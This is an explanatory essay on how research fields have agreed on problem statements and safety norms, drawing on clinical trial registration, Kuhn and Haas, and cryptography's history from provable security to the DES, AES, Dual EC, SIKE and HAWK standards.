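# How research communities have agreed on safety norms and shared problem statements: historical precedents

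## What does it mean for a field to agree on a problem or a safety norm?

During the 1980s cryptographers came to accept a mathematical definition of what it means for a cipher to keep a message secret, and they could then work out whether a new cipher met it. Programmers in the late 1960s agreed that software was in crisis, but they then failed to agree on a remedy and had no common way to tell when anyone had dealt with the problem.

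Many research communities have tried to agree on what is dangerous or unreliable in their own work and on what members should do about it. A field converges when most of its members come to accept the same answer. Some fields converge on a problem and others on a rule of conduct, which is a separate achievement.

### Problem statements and norms

A shared problem statement is a description of what a field must solve, precise enough for its members to tell whether a proposed solution succeeds. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gives an example from astronomy in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For decades in the eighteenth century, scientists tried and failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at short distances. In Kuhn's view, this would have replaced the puzzle with a new one without solving it. The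 field kept the law, and in 1750 one of its members successfully derived the motion from it.

A safety norm is a rule of conduct that members of a field expect one another to follow in order to prevent harm, whether or not a law requires it. The expectation is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from habits (people brush their teeth whatever they expect of others) and from privately held beliefs. One of its examples is the Ik, a people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. Starving hunters went out alone to avoid sharing their catch. Sharing had become rare, but the norm evidently survived, because otherwise the hunters would have had no reason to hide.

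Excuses are also evidence of a norm. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, point to the United States explaining why it had to keep using land mines in Korea. It would not have needed to explain this if no norm against mines had been emerging.

A field can have a problem statement without a safety norm, as the astronomers did, or a safety norm without a problem statement. After the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutrals, and the first Geneva Convention made that a rule. Commanders could follow it without agreeing on a general test of what makes a war humane.

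Much of what fields have tried to turn into norms consists of a few habits of work. One is the security mindset, the habit of asking what would make a system fail, and especially how someone could make it fail on purpose. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good security professionals can't walk into a store without noticing how they might shoplift.

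Error tolerance means designing a system so that it stays safe when some of its parts or operators fail. The overflow hole in a washbasin does this for people who forget the tap. (It does nothing against someone who stuffs a cloth in the hole first, which is why error tolerance is no substitute for the security mindset.)

Careful specification means stating exactly what a system must and must not do before building or judging it. For example, a homeowner might write down "two coats of white on the walls, no paint on the sockets" before the decorator starts, so that both of them can check the job afterwards.

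### Four stages of convergence

A signed statement shows that a field has agreed on a norm in words. It takes separate evidence to show that members follow the norm in practice, that someone enforces it against those who don't, and that it reduces harm.

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, by Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, gives an unusually direct measurement of how far medical researchers' practice can differ from their stated commitments. It examined articles published in January 2019 by 333 open-access journals that required authors to state whether their data were available. In 1,792 papers, the authors said they were willing to share their data. When the researchers asked for the data, 254 of these authors replied, and about 7% of the 1,792 shared any. Each had made a specific, published promise about data they held. A declaration of general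 principles asks for less, and it is harder to tell when someone has broken it.

A public statement with many names on it can still make the second stage easier to reach, because it can correct people's mistaken guesses about what their colleagues think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a survey in which every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, most members of a field can privately favor a precaution while each supposes that the rest do not. These guesses matter because, according to the encyclopedia's reading of the experimental literature, behavior often follows what people think others expect of them more than what they personally believe is right.

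Clinical trials show the later stages, and show that they can happen out of order. If researchers publish only the trials that turn out well, doctors get a false picture of a treatment. A public registry that lists every trial at its start lets others see which ones went unpublished. In 2004 registration was still largely voluntary, and registries held a small proportion of trials. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a paper only if its trial had been registered. Registration had to come before the first patient enrolled, a rule that *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) repeated the following May. The threat of enforcement came before most of the practice. According to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, registration then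 rose massively and became the norm.

Measured compliance with the registration rule depends on whether late registration counts. A 2009 study found that 28% of the trials in ten leading journals had no registration. Registration before the first patient enrolled was much rarer. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a systematic review in which it rose from 3% of trials in 2009 to 21% in 2013. Later studies of narrower groups found rates of 58.6% in rheumatology and 69% among trials from Switzerland. This progress took well over a decade, and a large minority of trials still missed the requirement.

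The evidence for the fourth stage is thinner. According to the BMJ analysis, trials registered on time tend to have a lower risk of bias. But careful teams are probably the ones that register on time, so the correlation doesn't show whether the norm itself reduced that risk.

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink similarly divide the life of an international norm into emergence, a "cascade" in which it spreads quickly, and internalization, when people take it for granted and stop arguing about it. A tipping point separates emergence from cascade, and they think it rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and then about forty-eight more did so within twenty years. Many norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has a theory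 of why some do.

Their cycle ends when everyone takes the norm for granted. A safety norm needs a further step, checking that the precaution works, because a field can take a useless precaution for granted.

### Enforcement without law

The medical editors could impose their rule because researchers need to publish. They acted as a gatekeeper, a body that can exclude work or people from a field. Funders, insurers and large customers can also be gatekeepers.

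Compliance with a norm depends on whether the gatekeeper actually turns anyone away. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* compared trial reports that appeared in core clinical journals in November 2010. In the committee's own member journals, 38 of 39 reports (97%) gave a registration number. In other journals that said they followed the committee's requirements, 95 of 190 (50%) did, barely above the rate in journals that had not endorsed the requirements, where 33 of 73 (45%) did. Thirty-nine reports is a small sample, and the member journals include some of the most prestigious in medicine, which may attract better-run trials. Still, the gap between 97% and 50% is hard to explain by better-run trials alone.

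Gatekeepers also neglect their own rules. *Data-Sharing Statements Requested from Clinical Trials* found that, of 134 public-health journals whose instructions asked authors for a data-sharing statement, 36 had published trial reports without one. Even when a gatekeeper enforces a rule about statements, researchers may not share more data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 surgical trials from before a data-sharing policy with 65 from after it. The number with data-sharing statements rose from none to 11, but the number whose data an outside team could obtain stayed at two.

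Even a small organization can act as a gatekeeper. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, studied community biology laboratories, where amateurs and others do biology outside universities and companies. Many of these labs require members to follow a shared code of ethics. Some interview and screen applicants, or require people to work in pairs or groups. The labs practice this self-governance (rules that a field makes and applies to itself) in addition to following national biosafety law. No statute obliges a lab to turn away an applicant who won't accept the code, but the labs have a strong motive to be strict because one reckless member could damage the reputation of all of them.

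Where no gatekeeper exists, only the disapproval of colleagues can enforce a norm. That can be enough in a small field whose members depend on one another's good opinion, but it is weaker against someone who can turn to other employers or audiences.

### Two accounts of how fields converge

Kuhn begins by describing a science before it has a common framework. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction to be fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others thought of electricity as a fluid, which helped explain conduction but little else. Every author had to argue for the foundations of the field from scratch, and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature.

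The rivalry between schools ended when Benjamin Franklin solved a problem by explaining how the Leyden jar worked. The jar, an early device for storing charge, came from the fluid school's idea of bottling electricity. Franklin's theory never fully accounted for why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it did better than its rivals, and the next generation built on it. Kuhn adds that in such transitions a few people always cling to the older views, and the profession simply stops reading them.

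Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for a concrete achievement that others take as their model. A paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them. It also supplies the standard by which people judge later solutions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, and a shared problem statement needs to do the same. Kuhn thought scientists could agree that Newton had solved a problem while disagreeing about what exactly made his work a solution, so a field may agree on an example well before anyone can write down a rule for what counts as a solution.

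Applied to safety, Kuhn's account predicts that a field will converge once somebody produces a solution good enough to copy, and that conferences and declarations before then will change little. A puzzle in Kuhn's sense must have an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. Problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace may have neither. A community with a paradigm tends to drop questions that it can't put in puzzle form, however much society cares about them. A field might therefore converge on the part of its safety problem that it knows how to solve, and treat the rest as outside its responsibility.

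This use of Kuhn calls for caution because he was writing about the natural sciences. He observed that new journals and societies have usually accompanied a science's first paradigm, but he exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet an outside need. A field devoted to safety could have its own journals and societies and still lack a common framework.

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on how states coordinate policy, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) described how governments look for people to explain technical problems they don't understand. Those people may form what Haas calls an epistemic community, a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Such a community is narrower than a profession, so economists as a whole would not qualify, but Keynesian economists could.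 It also differs from a lobby, because its members would withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence undermined their causal beliefs. In the dispute over whaling, the whale biologists fitted this description, but the whaling industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not.

According to Haas, officials often ignore such experts until a crisis shows them how little they understand. The experts can then define the problem and rule out some of the options. If they also get posts in government agencies, their view can outlast the crisis. So convergence should follow a shock if a group with a common diagnosis is already in place, and what people agree on should depend on which group that is. The group may be wrong, since Haas says that consensual knowledge is not necessarily truth. This is one more reason to keep the fourth stage separate from the others.

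Haas's and Kuhn's accounts lead to different expectations when a disaster strikes a field that has no solved example to copy. Haas's account suggests that new rules would follow fairly soon if organized experts are available, while Kuhn's suggests that the field's schools of thought would keep arguing. Both could be right, since a field might adopt norms while its members still disagree about the underlying problem.

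Neither theory has been tested much on safety questions. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had developed little since Haas's article, and that most of the research consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists.

### The choice of cases

The historical cases come from cryptography, computer security, programming, fault-tolerant computing, accident-prone industries, biology and nuclear physics. In each, practitioners faced a danger or a kind of failure that arose from their own work and tried to agree on what to do about it. The selection deliberately includes fields that agreed only in words, fields that agreed on a definition and later regretted it, and fields that never agreed.

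The historical record leans toward successes. A norm that took hold leaves behind textbooks, anniversaries and people who are proud of having been there, while a proposal that was dropped after two meetings may leave nothing. The best-known case is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Advocates of self-governance in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI have since cited it as a model. Sundaram thinks its reputation as a model mostly shows how poorly people understand good self-governance.

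## How did cryptographers come to agree on what "secure" means?

In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, the inventors of the RSA cipher, published a way for two people to play poker over a communication channel without a trusted dealer. The computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) that he saw a problem as soon as he got the paper. A player couldn't decrypt the opponent's cards, but could easily compute one bit of information about each of them, which is enough to ruin a game of poker.

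In most cryptography before 1982, someone proposed a scheme, other people attacked it, and it counted as secure until an attack succeeded. Phillip Rogaway writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that the only source of confidence in a scheme was that smart people had tried to break it and failed. The inventors of the poker scheme had no agreed definition of what it had to hide, so they couldn't check the scheme against one before publishing.

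The cryptographer Mihir Bellare told Communications of the ACM, in *Proofs Probable*, that in 2,000 years nobody had seriously asked what it means to break a cipher. That is slightly unfair to Claude Shannon, who defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s. But Shannon's definition assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, and a cipher can meet it only with a key as long as the message, so designers of everyday ciphers could not hope to meet it.

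### Defining the goal first

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali were graduate students when they took up the question. The public-key ciphers of the time relied on trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) compared encrypting with such a function to covering your face with a handkerchief. Strangers can't tell who you are, but your mother can, and everybody can still see your height and hair color. Similarly, a function might be hard to reverse in general but easy for numbers that encode English sentences. It might also hide a message as a whole while giving away parts of it.

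*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defined a cipher as secure if anything an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its encrypted form could also be computed efficiently without seeing the encrypted form. Suppose 70% of a general's messages are orders to attack. Anyone who guesses "attack" every time will be right 70% of the time. The cipher is secure if no attacker with limited computing power can do noticeably better after seeing the encrypted message, and if the same holds for every other question about the message's contents.

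This definition includes a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. Here the attacker sees the encrypted message, has limited computing time, and succeeds by learning anything.

No cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way can meet this standard. With a public-key cipher, an attacker who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both and compare the results with the intercepted message. Goldwasser and Micali therefore added randomness to their cipher, which encrypts one bit at a time. A toy version based on the number 15 uses the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. Square numbers can leave a remainder of 1 or 4 when divided by 15, but never 2 or 8. To send the bit 1, the sender picks 1 or 4 at random, and to send the bit 0, the sender picks 2 or 8 at random. A receiver who knows that 15 is 3 times 5 can tell the pairs apart by dividing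 by 3, since 1 and 4 leave a remainder of 1, while 2 and 8 leave a remainder of 2. For very large numbers, Goldwasser and Micali knew of no efficient way to make this distinction without the factors, a problem Gauss had discussed in 1801.

They then proved that anyone who could break the cipher could also solve Gauss's problem. This kind of argument is called a reduction. Michael Rabin had already used a simple one for a cipher that squares the message and keeps the remainder. Suppose someone builds a box that breaks Rabin's cipher by finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder. The owner can use the box to factor numbers. To factor 15, the owner might pick 2, square it and feed 4 into the box. The 4 doesn't reveal that it came from 2, and the box could just as easily return 7, since 49 also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The difference between 7 and 2 is 5, which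 is a factor of 15. With large numbers this works about half the time, so a few tries are enough. If factoring is hard, then nobody can build the box.

Goldwasser and Micali pointed out a gap in what Rabin's argument established. The argument needs a box that works on arbitrary numbers. A box that worked only on meaningful messages could decrypt everyone's mail and still be useless for factoring. So cryptographers had proofs before 1982, but the proofs concerned the wrong goal. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Oded Goldreich argues that the real novelty of the 1980s was what people proved.

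Kuhn's account fits this episode well. Goldwasser and Micali offered a definition of security together with a cipher that met it, and others followed their example. Rogaway warns that this simplifies the history, since Manuel Blum, Micali and Andrew Yao did similar work on another problem at nearly the same time. By 2004, according to Rogaway, roughly half the papers at the top cryptography conferences gave a definition, then a scheme, then a proof.

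### A definition worked through

That other problem was generating random numbers, which Rogaway uses to show how a vague idea becomes a definition. Computers often need long strings of random bits when they have only short ones. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that should look random. The vague idea that needs a definition here is "look random".

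Rogaway first defines a generator, without regard to quality, as any function that turns n bits into N bits, where N is larger than n. By this definition, a function that ignores its 100-bit seed and always outputs 200 zeros is a generator, though a very bad one.

The second step measures how bad. Imagine a program D, the distinguisher, which can press a button and receive a string. In game 1, each press runs the generator on a fresh random seed and hands D the output. In game 0, each press hands D a truly random string of the same length. D has to work out which game it is in, and outputs 1 for game 1 or 0 for game 0. Its advantage is

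Adv(D) = Pr[D outputs 1 in game 1] − Pr[D outputs 1 in game 0]

A distinguisher's advantage is 0 if it guesses blindly and 1 if it is never wrong. D can test the generator of zeros by pressing the button once and outputting 1 if it sees 200 zeros. It always sees them in game 1, but in game 0 the bits are random, so the probability of 200 zeros is only 2⁻²⁰⁰. D's advantage is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is nearly the worst possible result for a generator.

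However, given enough time, a distinguisher can defeat any generator by trying every possible seed and checking whether any of them produces the string it was given. With a 100-bit seed, a machine that tried a billion seeds a second would need about 40 trillion years. A useful definition has to disregard attacks like this one, and cryptographers have done so in two ways.

The older definition is asymptotic, meaning that it describes security as the seed length grows. A generator is secure if every distinguisher whose running time is polynomial in the seed length has an advantage that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length. This definition is convenient for proving general theorems, but an engineer can't use it to choose a specific key length.

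Some people misread an asymptotic theorem to mean that a well-known generator, running with a 768-bit number, could safely output 9 bits at each step. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) reports that when actual numbers were put into the best available results, one of them guaranteed security only against attackers with a negative running time, which is impossible.

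The other way is concrete security, which Bellare and Rogaway popularized. Cryptographers using this approach state how large an advantage an attacker with given resources could have, rather than classifying a scheme as secure or insecure. Users then decide how large an advantage is acceptable.

### From theory to working systems

Bellare and Rogaway studied under Micali at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then joined IBM. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) recalls planning to spend two or three years bringing the science to "crypto-illiterate practitioners," and calls the idea as naive as it was arrogant. Practitioners turned out to be working on problems the theorists had never heard of.

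Bellare and Rogaway's colleagues at IBM dealt with the gap between theory and practice by keeping the two kinds of work separate. They wrote elegant theory papers for conferences, but used intuition and cleverness to design or fix real products. Bellare and Rogaway disliked this approach to products because it meant giving up the habit of defining a problem before trying to solve it.

The first practical problem Bellare and Rogaway met was Kerberos, a system that lets computers on a network prove who they are and obtain temporary keys. It came from MIT, but no MIT cryptographer had helped to create it, and Rogaway had never heard of it. None of the papers he and Bellare could find defined its goal. One explanation was a play in which Athena, a developer, proposes a design, her friend Euripides breaks it, and they repeat this until Euripides has no more complaints. Rogaway saw this as the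 method that cryptographers had learned to avoid. When he told Jeff Schiller, a leading figure behind Kerberos, that the system had no foundation, Schiller apparently phoned Micali to ask what kind of lunatic he had trained.

Kerberos proved too complicated to define at first, so the pair started with a simpler two-party problem. In their 1993 model, the attacker carries all the messages and may alter them, replay them, start new conversations, and even obtain some of the keys from other conversations. A protocol for distributing keys is secure if the attacker still can't tell a fresh key from a random string. They extended the definition to three parties in 1995, but Charles Rackoff soon produced an example showing that the new version was too weak for some uses, and they later repaired it. Rogaway thinks that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain mistakes, and that a good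 definition survives them.

Their work on message authentication codes shows how concrete security can help an engineer. A message authentication code is a short tag that lets someone who shares a secret key with the sender check where a message came from. CBC-MAC, a widely standardized method, builds the tag from a blockcipher, which scrambles fixed-size blocks under a key. CBC-MAC encrypts the first block of the message, combines the result with the second block, encrypts again, and continues to the end of the message, where the last result becomes the tag.

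Nobody had proved that this worked, and at first Bellare and Rogaway thought that nobody could. A blockcipher has a fixed size, so an asymptotic definition, which depends on something growing, has no grip on it. Dropping asymptotics solved the problem. With Joe Kilian they showed how to turn any attacker B who forges tags into an attacker A, of similar speed, against the blockcipher itself:

Adv(A against the blockcipher) ≥ Adv(B against CBC-MAC) − 2m²q²/2ⁿ

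Here q is the number of messages B has seen tagged, m is the number of blocks in each, and n is the number of bits in a block. The messages must all have the same length, because CBC-MAC is insecure when lengths vary.

Rogaway gives the example of a billion messages of one kilobyte each, tagged with the standard blockcipher AES. AES has 128-bit blocks, so each message has 64 of them. A billion is about 2³⁰, so the last term is 2 × 2¹² × 2⁶⁰ / 2¹²⁸, or 2⁻⁵⁵. The chance of a forgery is therefore at most 2⁻⁵⁵ (about one in 36 quadrillion) above the insecurity of AES itself. Engineers can use the same calculation to compare ciphers. For the older cipher DES, which has 64-bit blocks, it gives a number far above 1, which guarantees nothing.

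### Why practitioners held out

Even so, the approach took years to catch on. Theorists found problems like Kerberos alien and dull, and practitioners felt the same about definitions and proofs. The practitioners had some good reasons, since the theory's asymptotic language was hard to follow and many of its early constructions were far too slow to be practical. Goldwasser and Micali's cipher, for example, turns each bit into a very large number. The two groups went to different conferences, and neither thought the other had much to say. In the late 1990s, Bellare wrote in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that only a few years earlier, mostly theoreticians had known about provable security.

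Rogaway concludes that a definition has to capture something a community wants defined, in a form the community can use. He recommends looking for problems that practitioners already spend time and money on, since those problems probably matter. He also guesses that definitions could transform other parts of computer science, and some researchers have since tried to apply them to AI.

A community may need a definition without noticing. For decades, engineers wanted to keep messages both private and safe from tampering, and they assumed they could combine a tool for each, but several ways of combining them don't work. Nobody defined the joint goal, authenticated encryption, until about 2000. Shortly afterwards, the US National Security Agency (NSA) released a scheme for it, which Rogaway broke in less than a day and three other researchers also broke right away. Rogaway thinks the scheme failed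 because the NSA's designers lacked the definition, and that anyone who understood it could see the flaw. He isn't a neutral judge, because he had helped to write the definition, but the NSA certainly had plenty of skilled cryptographers.

Authenticated encryption is also the best evidence that a definition reduced harm. A long series of attacks had targeted how TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, combined encryption with tags. TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated encryption, and in 2016 Rogaway expected this to end them.

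Many researchers can also end up working on the wrong problem. Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people use it and whether they find interesting things to say with it. Yet he considers one popular goal that he worked on himself nearly pointless. In it, Alice learns only that Bob was present a moment ago.

### The dispute over proofs

Proof eventually became something that gatekeepers demanded. According to Koblitz and Menezes, anyone who brings a new protocol to the most prestigious conferences without a proof should expect sharp criticism and rejection. The two have published critiques of this norm since 2004. They accept that proofs make designers more precise and can rule out whole classes of attack. Their complaint is that the word "proof" suggests certainty to outsiders, when a security proof covers only a mathematical model and depends on unproved assumptions. (SIKE and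 HAWK, two proposed quantum-resistant schemes, failed although reductions supported them.)

One of their examples is Bluetooth pairing, in which each device sends the other a point on a curve, given by two coordinates, x and y. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this was secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke every implementation. Their attacker intercepts the points and changes each y to zero. The six-digit numbers still match because the devices compute them from the x coordinates alone, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a secret key of zero, which the attacker also knows. Lindell had treated each point as a single abstract object and included the whole of it in the check, so his proof covered a version of the protocol that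 would have caught the attack but that the devices didn't use.

In other cases the proof itself was wrong. Rogaway designed an authenticated-encryption scheme called OCB2 and published it with a proof in 2004. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2009, and researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame the way the field publishes, because authors rush to meet conference deadlines and usually put proofs in appendices that reviewers needn't read. Bellare and Rogaway had themselves warned that many proofs in cryptography had become essentially unverifiable.

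Goldreich replied to the first of the critiques in 2006. He argued that rigor matters more in cryptography than anywhere else, because an attacker will look for exactly the situation the designer didn't imagine, which makes the designer's intuition a poor guide. He blamed many failures on bad definitions. For example, some texts called a cipher secure if nobody could recover its key, but a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged passes that test. He thought the remedy for mistaken proofs was more careful proofs, and his *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* described such mistakes as rare.

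Goldreich's diagnosis fits Bluetooth, where Lindell's proof was correct but covered the wrong protocol. It doesn't fit OCB2. Koblitz and Menezes list flawed proofs for more than forty types of protocol, which makes "rare" hard to accept without knowing how many proofs were sound. It would be most useful to compare the failure rates of schemes with and without proofs. Goldreich asserts that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often, but he gives no count, and a list of failed proofs can't show whether he is right.

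The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Koblitz's web page describes many of the responses to *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (2007) as "angry and emotional," but both sides want clear definitions and accept that models can be wrong. They differ on what to do when there is no proof. Koblitz and Menezes would rely on sound engineering and attempts to break systems, while Goldreich would treat any unproved claim as a conjecture. Many practical proofs assume that a hash function, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint, behaves perfectly randomly. On this question the two sides swap their expected roles. Goldreich would like to abolish the assumption, and Koblitz and Menezes defend it because two decades of effort have broken only contrived examples.

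### Invented or discovered?

Goldreich regards cryptography as a science. Rogaway treats him as the leading example of a realist, someone who thinks a field has its present form because it reflects how things are. On this view, another community of cryptographers would eventually have arrived at much the same definitions. Rogaway instead thinks cryptographers constructed their field, and that its form reflects their tastes and history.

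He points out that provable security dominates cryptography in the United States much more than in Europe, while the study of how to break ciphers that use shared keys has flourished in Europe, Israel and Japan. His other example is the definition of shared-key encryption that he and his colleagues wrote in 1997. It required encryption to use random bits but to protect only privacy, and they didn't notice that they were making a choice. Users often assumed that encryption also prevented tampering, and programmers often supplied bad random bits. The later definition of authenticated encryption changed both features, and it was the one that caught on.

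The best evidence for the realists is that very different definitions of security have turned out to be equivalent, which would be a strange coincidence if the definition were only a matter of taste. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) examined three very different definitions of a secure cipher, two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Yao. Rogaway himself notes that Goldwasser and Micali had proved their definition equivalent to alternatives that looked very different.

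Both views can be right about different things. Cryptographers chose to make privacy the goal and to assume that the attacker had limited computing time, and they could have chosen otherwise. But whether a given cipher met the resulting definition, and which other definitions were equivalent to it, were mathematical facts they couldn't choose. A field can choose the wrong goal without noticing, because every later proof can be correct without addressing what users wanted to know.

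## How did attacking one another's work in public become a norm?

Cryptographers kept attacking one another's ciphers even after they learned to prove things about their security. A proof covers only the attacks that its definition of security allows for, so someone still has to look for other attacks. For most of history, the people who did this worked for governments and kept their findings secret.

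### Assuming the enemy knows the design

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The best known, Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key overnight, but replacing a cipher system takes much longer. Claude Shannon later put the idea as "The enemy knows the system being used."

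Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that keeping a well-built system's design secret may make it harder to attack, because attackers must first work out how it operates. But relying on secrecy is dangerous because it gives designers a false sense of security.

Kerckhoffs told designers to assume that the enemy knew the design, but following this principle doesn't require publishing it. An intelligence agency can have its own staff play the enemy, much as the US military did when it had teams break into its own computers. Publishing is useful because it lets people who don't work for the designer look for flaws.

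Designers may be poor at finding flaws in their own work. Schneier wrote in his 2008 essay on the security mindset that good engineers think about how to make things work, and that thinking about how to make them fail doesn't come naturally. He and a friend once opened an ant farm and found a card to send to the manufacturer, which would mail them some ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he gave it.

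Schneier suspected that this habit was partly innate, and thought cryptography or safecracking far easier to teach. He was therefore curious about Tadayoshi Kohno's course at the University of Washington, where Kohno was trying to teach the habit. Kohno's students posted security reviews of everyday things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could have done so. The reviews show that students can find flaws when a teacher asks them to look. Schneier had no evidence on whether they would later look for flaws in their own designs.

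A field can partly get around this problem by having rivals question the design. This works only if the rivals can see the design and have a reason to spend months on it, and if someone acts on what they find. American encryption standards have lacked each of these conditions at different times.

### From DES to open contests

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher that civilian agencies and businesses could use. IBM's proposal became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The bureau published the complete cipher, which scrambles data using eight small tables of numbers. But IBM kept its reasons for choosing those numbers secret at the request of the NSA, which had advised on the design. Critics suspected that the tables contained a back door, a hidden weakness that only its maker can use.

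They didn't find out until the 1990s. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM had known about the method twenty years earlier and had chosen the tables to withstand it. Outsiders couldn't have known that this secret had made DES stronger.

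The serious weakness in DES was its publicly known key length of only 56 bits. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a rich attacker could build a machine to try every key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one in 1998 for less than $250,000, and it found a key in 56 hours. The critics had been right about the key length, though their suspicions about the part of DES they couldn't examine were wrong.

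The bureau, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose the next cipher in an open contest. It announced the search for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 1997, required entrants to publish and justify their designs, and invited everyone to attack them. Fifteen designs qualified in 1998. When Deutsche Telekom's team presented a cipher called Magenta at the first conference, audience members found an attack on it the same day. NIST cut the list to five in 1999. In 2000 it chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2001 it made that cipher the standard. Two years later the NSA approved AES for top-secret information.

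The contest gave rival teams a reason to study one another's work, and academic publishing gave them another, since a young cryptographer can build a career on publishing attacks. According to Hall and colleagues, papers that describe attacks were once controversial at security conferences and are now common, though authors usually have to add some wider insight or a remedy.

### A standard that survived its critics

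NIST chose some of its standards differently. In 2006 it recommended four methods for generating random numbers, including Dual EC DRBG, which came from the NSA. This method was far slower than the others, and it used two fixed constants whose origin nobody had explained.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at a major cryptography conference. They showed that whoever picked the generator's constants could have kept a secret number relating one to the other. Anyone who knew this number could predict the rest of the generator's output from a small sample, and so work out the keys people made from that output. Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse the NSA of doing this, and had no way to tell whether it had.

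NIST kept Dual EC for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual EC, and dropped it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in a widely used product. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. Others could also exploit the design. In 2015 Juniper Networks discovered unauthorized code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that someone had replaced one of the Dual EC constants.

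The public attack on Dual EC worked, but enforcement failed. Much of the difference from AES probably comes from the burden of proof. In a contest, serious doubt is enough to eliminate an entrant because NIST can pick another. Dual EC was already a standard, so its critics effectively had to show that a back door existed, and only the person holding the secret number could have shown that.

### SIKE and HAWK

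NIST returned to the contest format in December 2016, when it asked for ciphers and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the public-key cryptography now in use. Researchers broke several of the entries within weeks of their publication.

SIKE lasted much longer. It was based on an idea from 2011 and reached the contest's fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. The attack relied on a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, but apparently nobody who knew the theorem well had examined SIKE with it in mind.

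HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. It was entered in a further contest that NIST opened in 2022. NIST asked researchers to attack the candidates throughout the contest. In December 2025, NIST mathematician Yi-Kai Liu encouraged researchers to break the candidates and look for errors in their proofs, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025). HAWK was one of the nine candidates that survived to the third round in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026).

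HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The secret key is a simple description of a grid, and the public key is a scrambled description of the same grid. An attacker has to recover a simple description from the scrambled one. Some grids make this easier because they have symmetries, just as graph paper looks the same after a quarter turn. The cryptographers Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that finding a suitable extra symmetry in HAWK's grids would make the attack much easier, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one.

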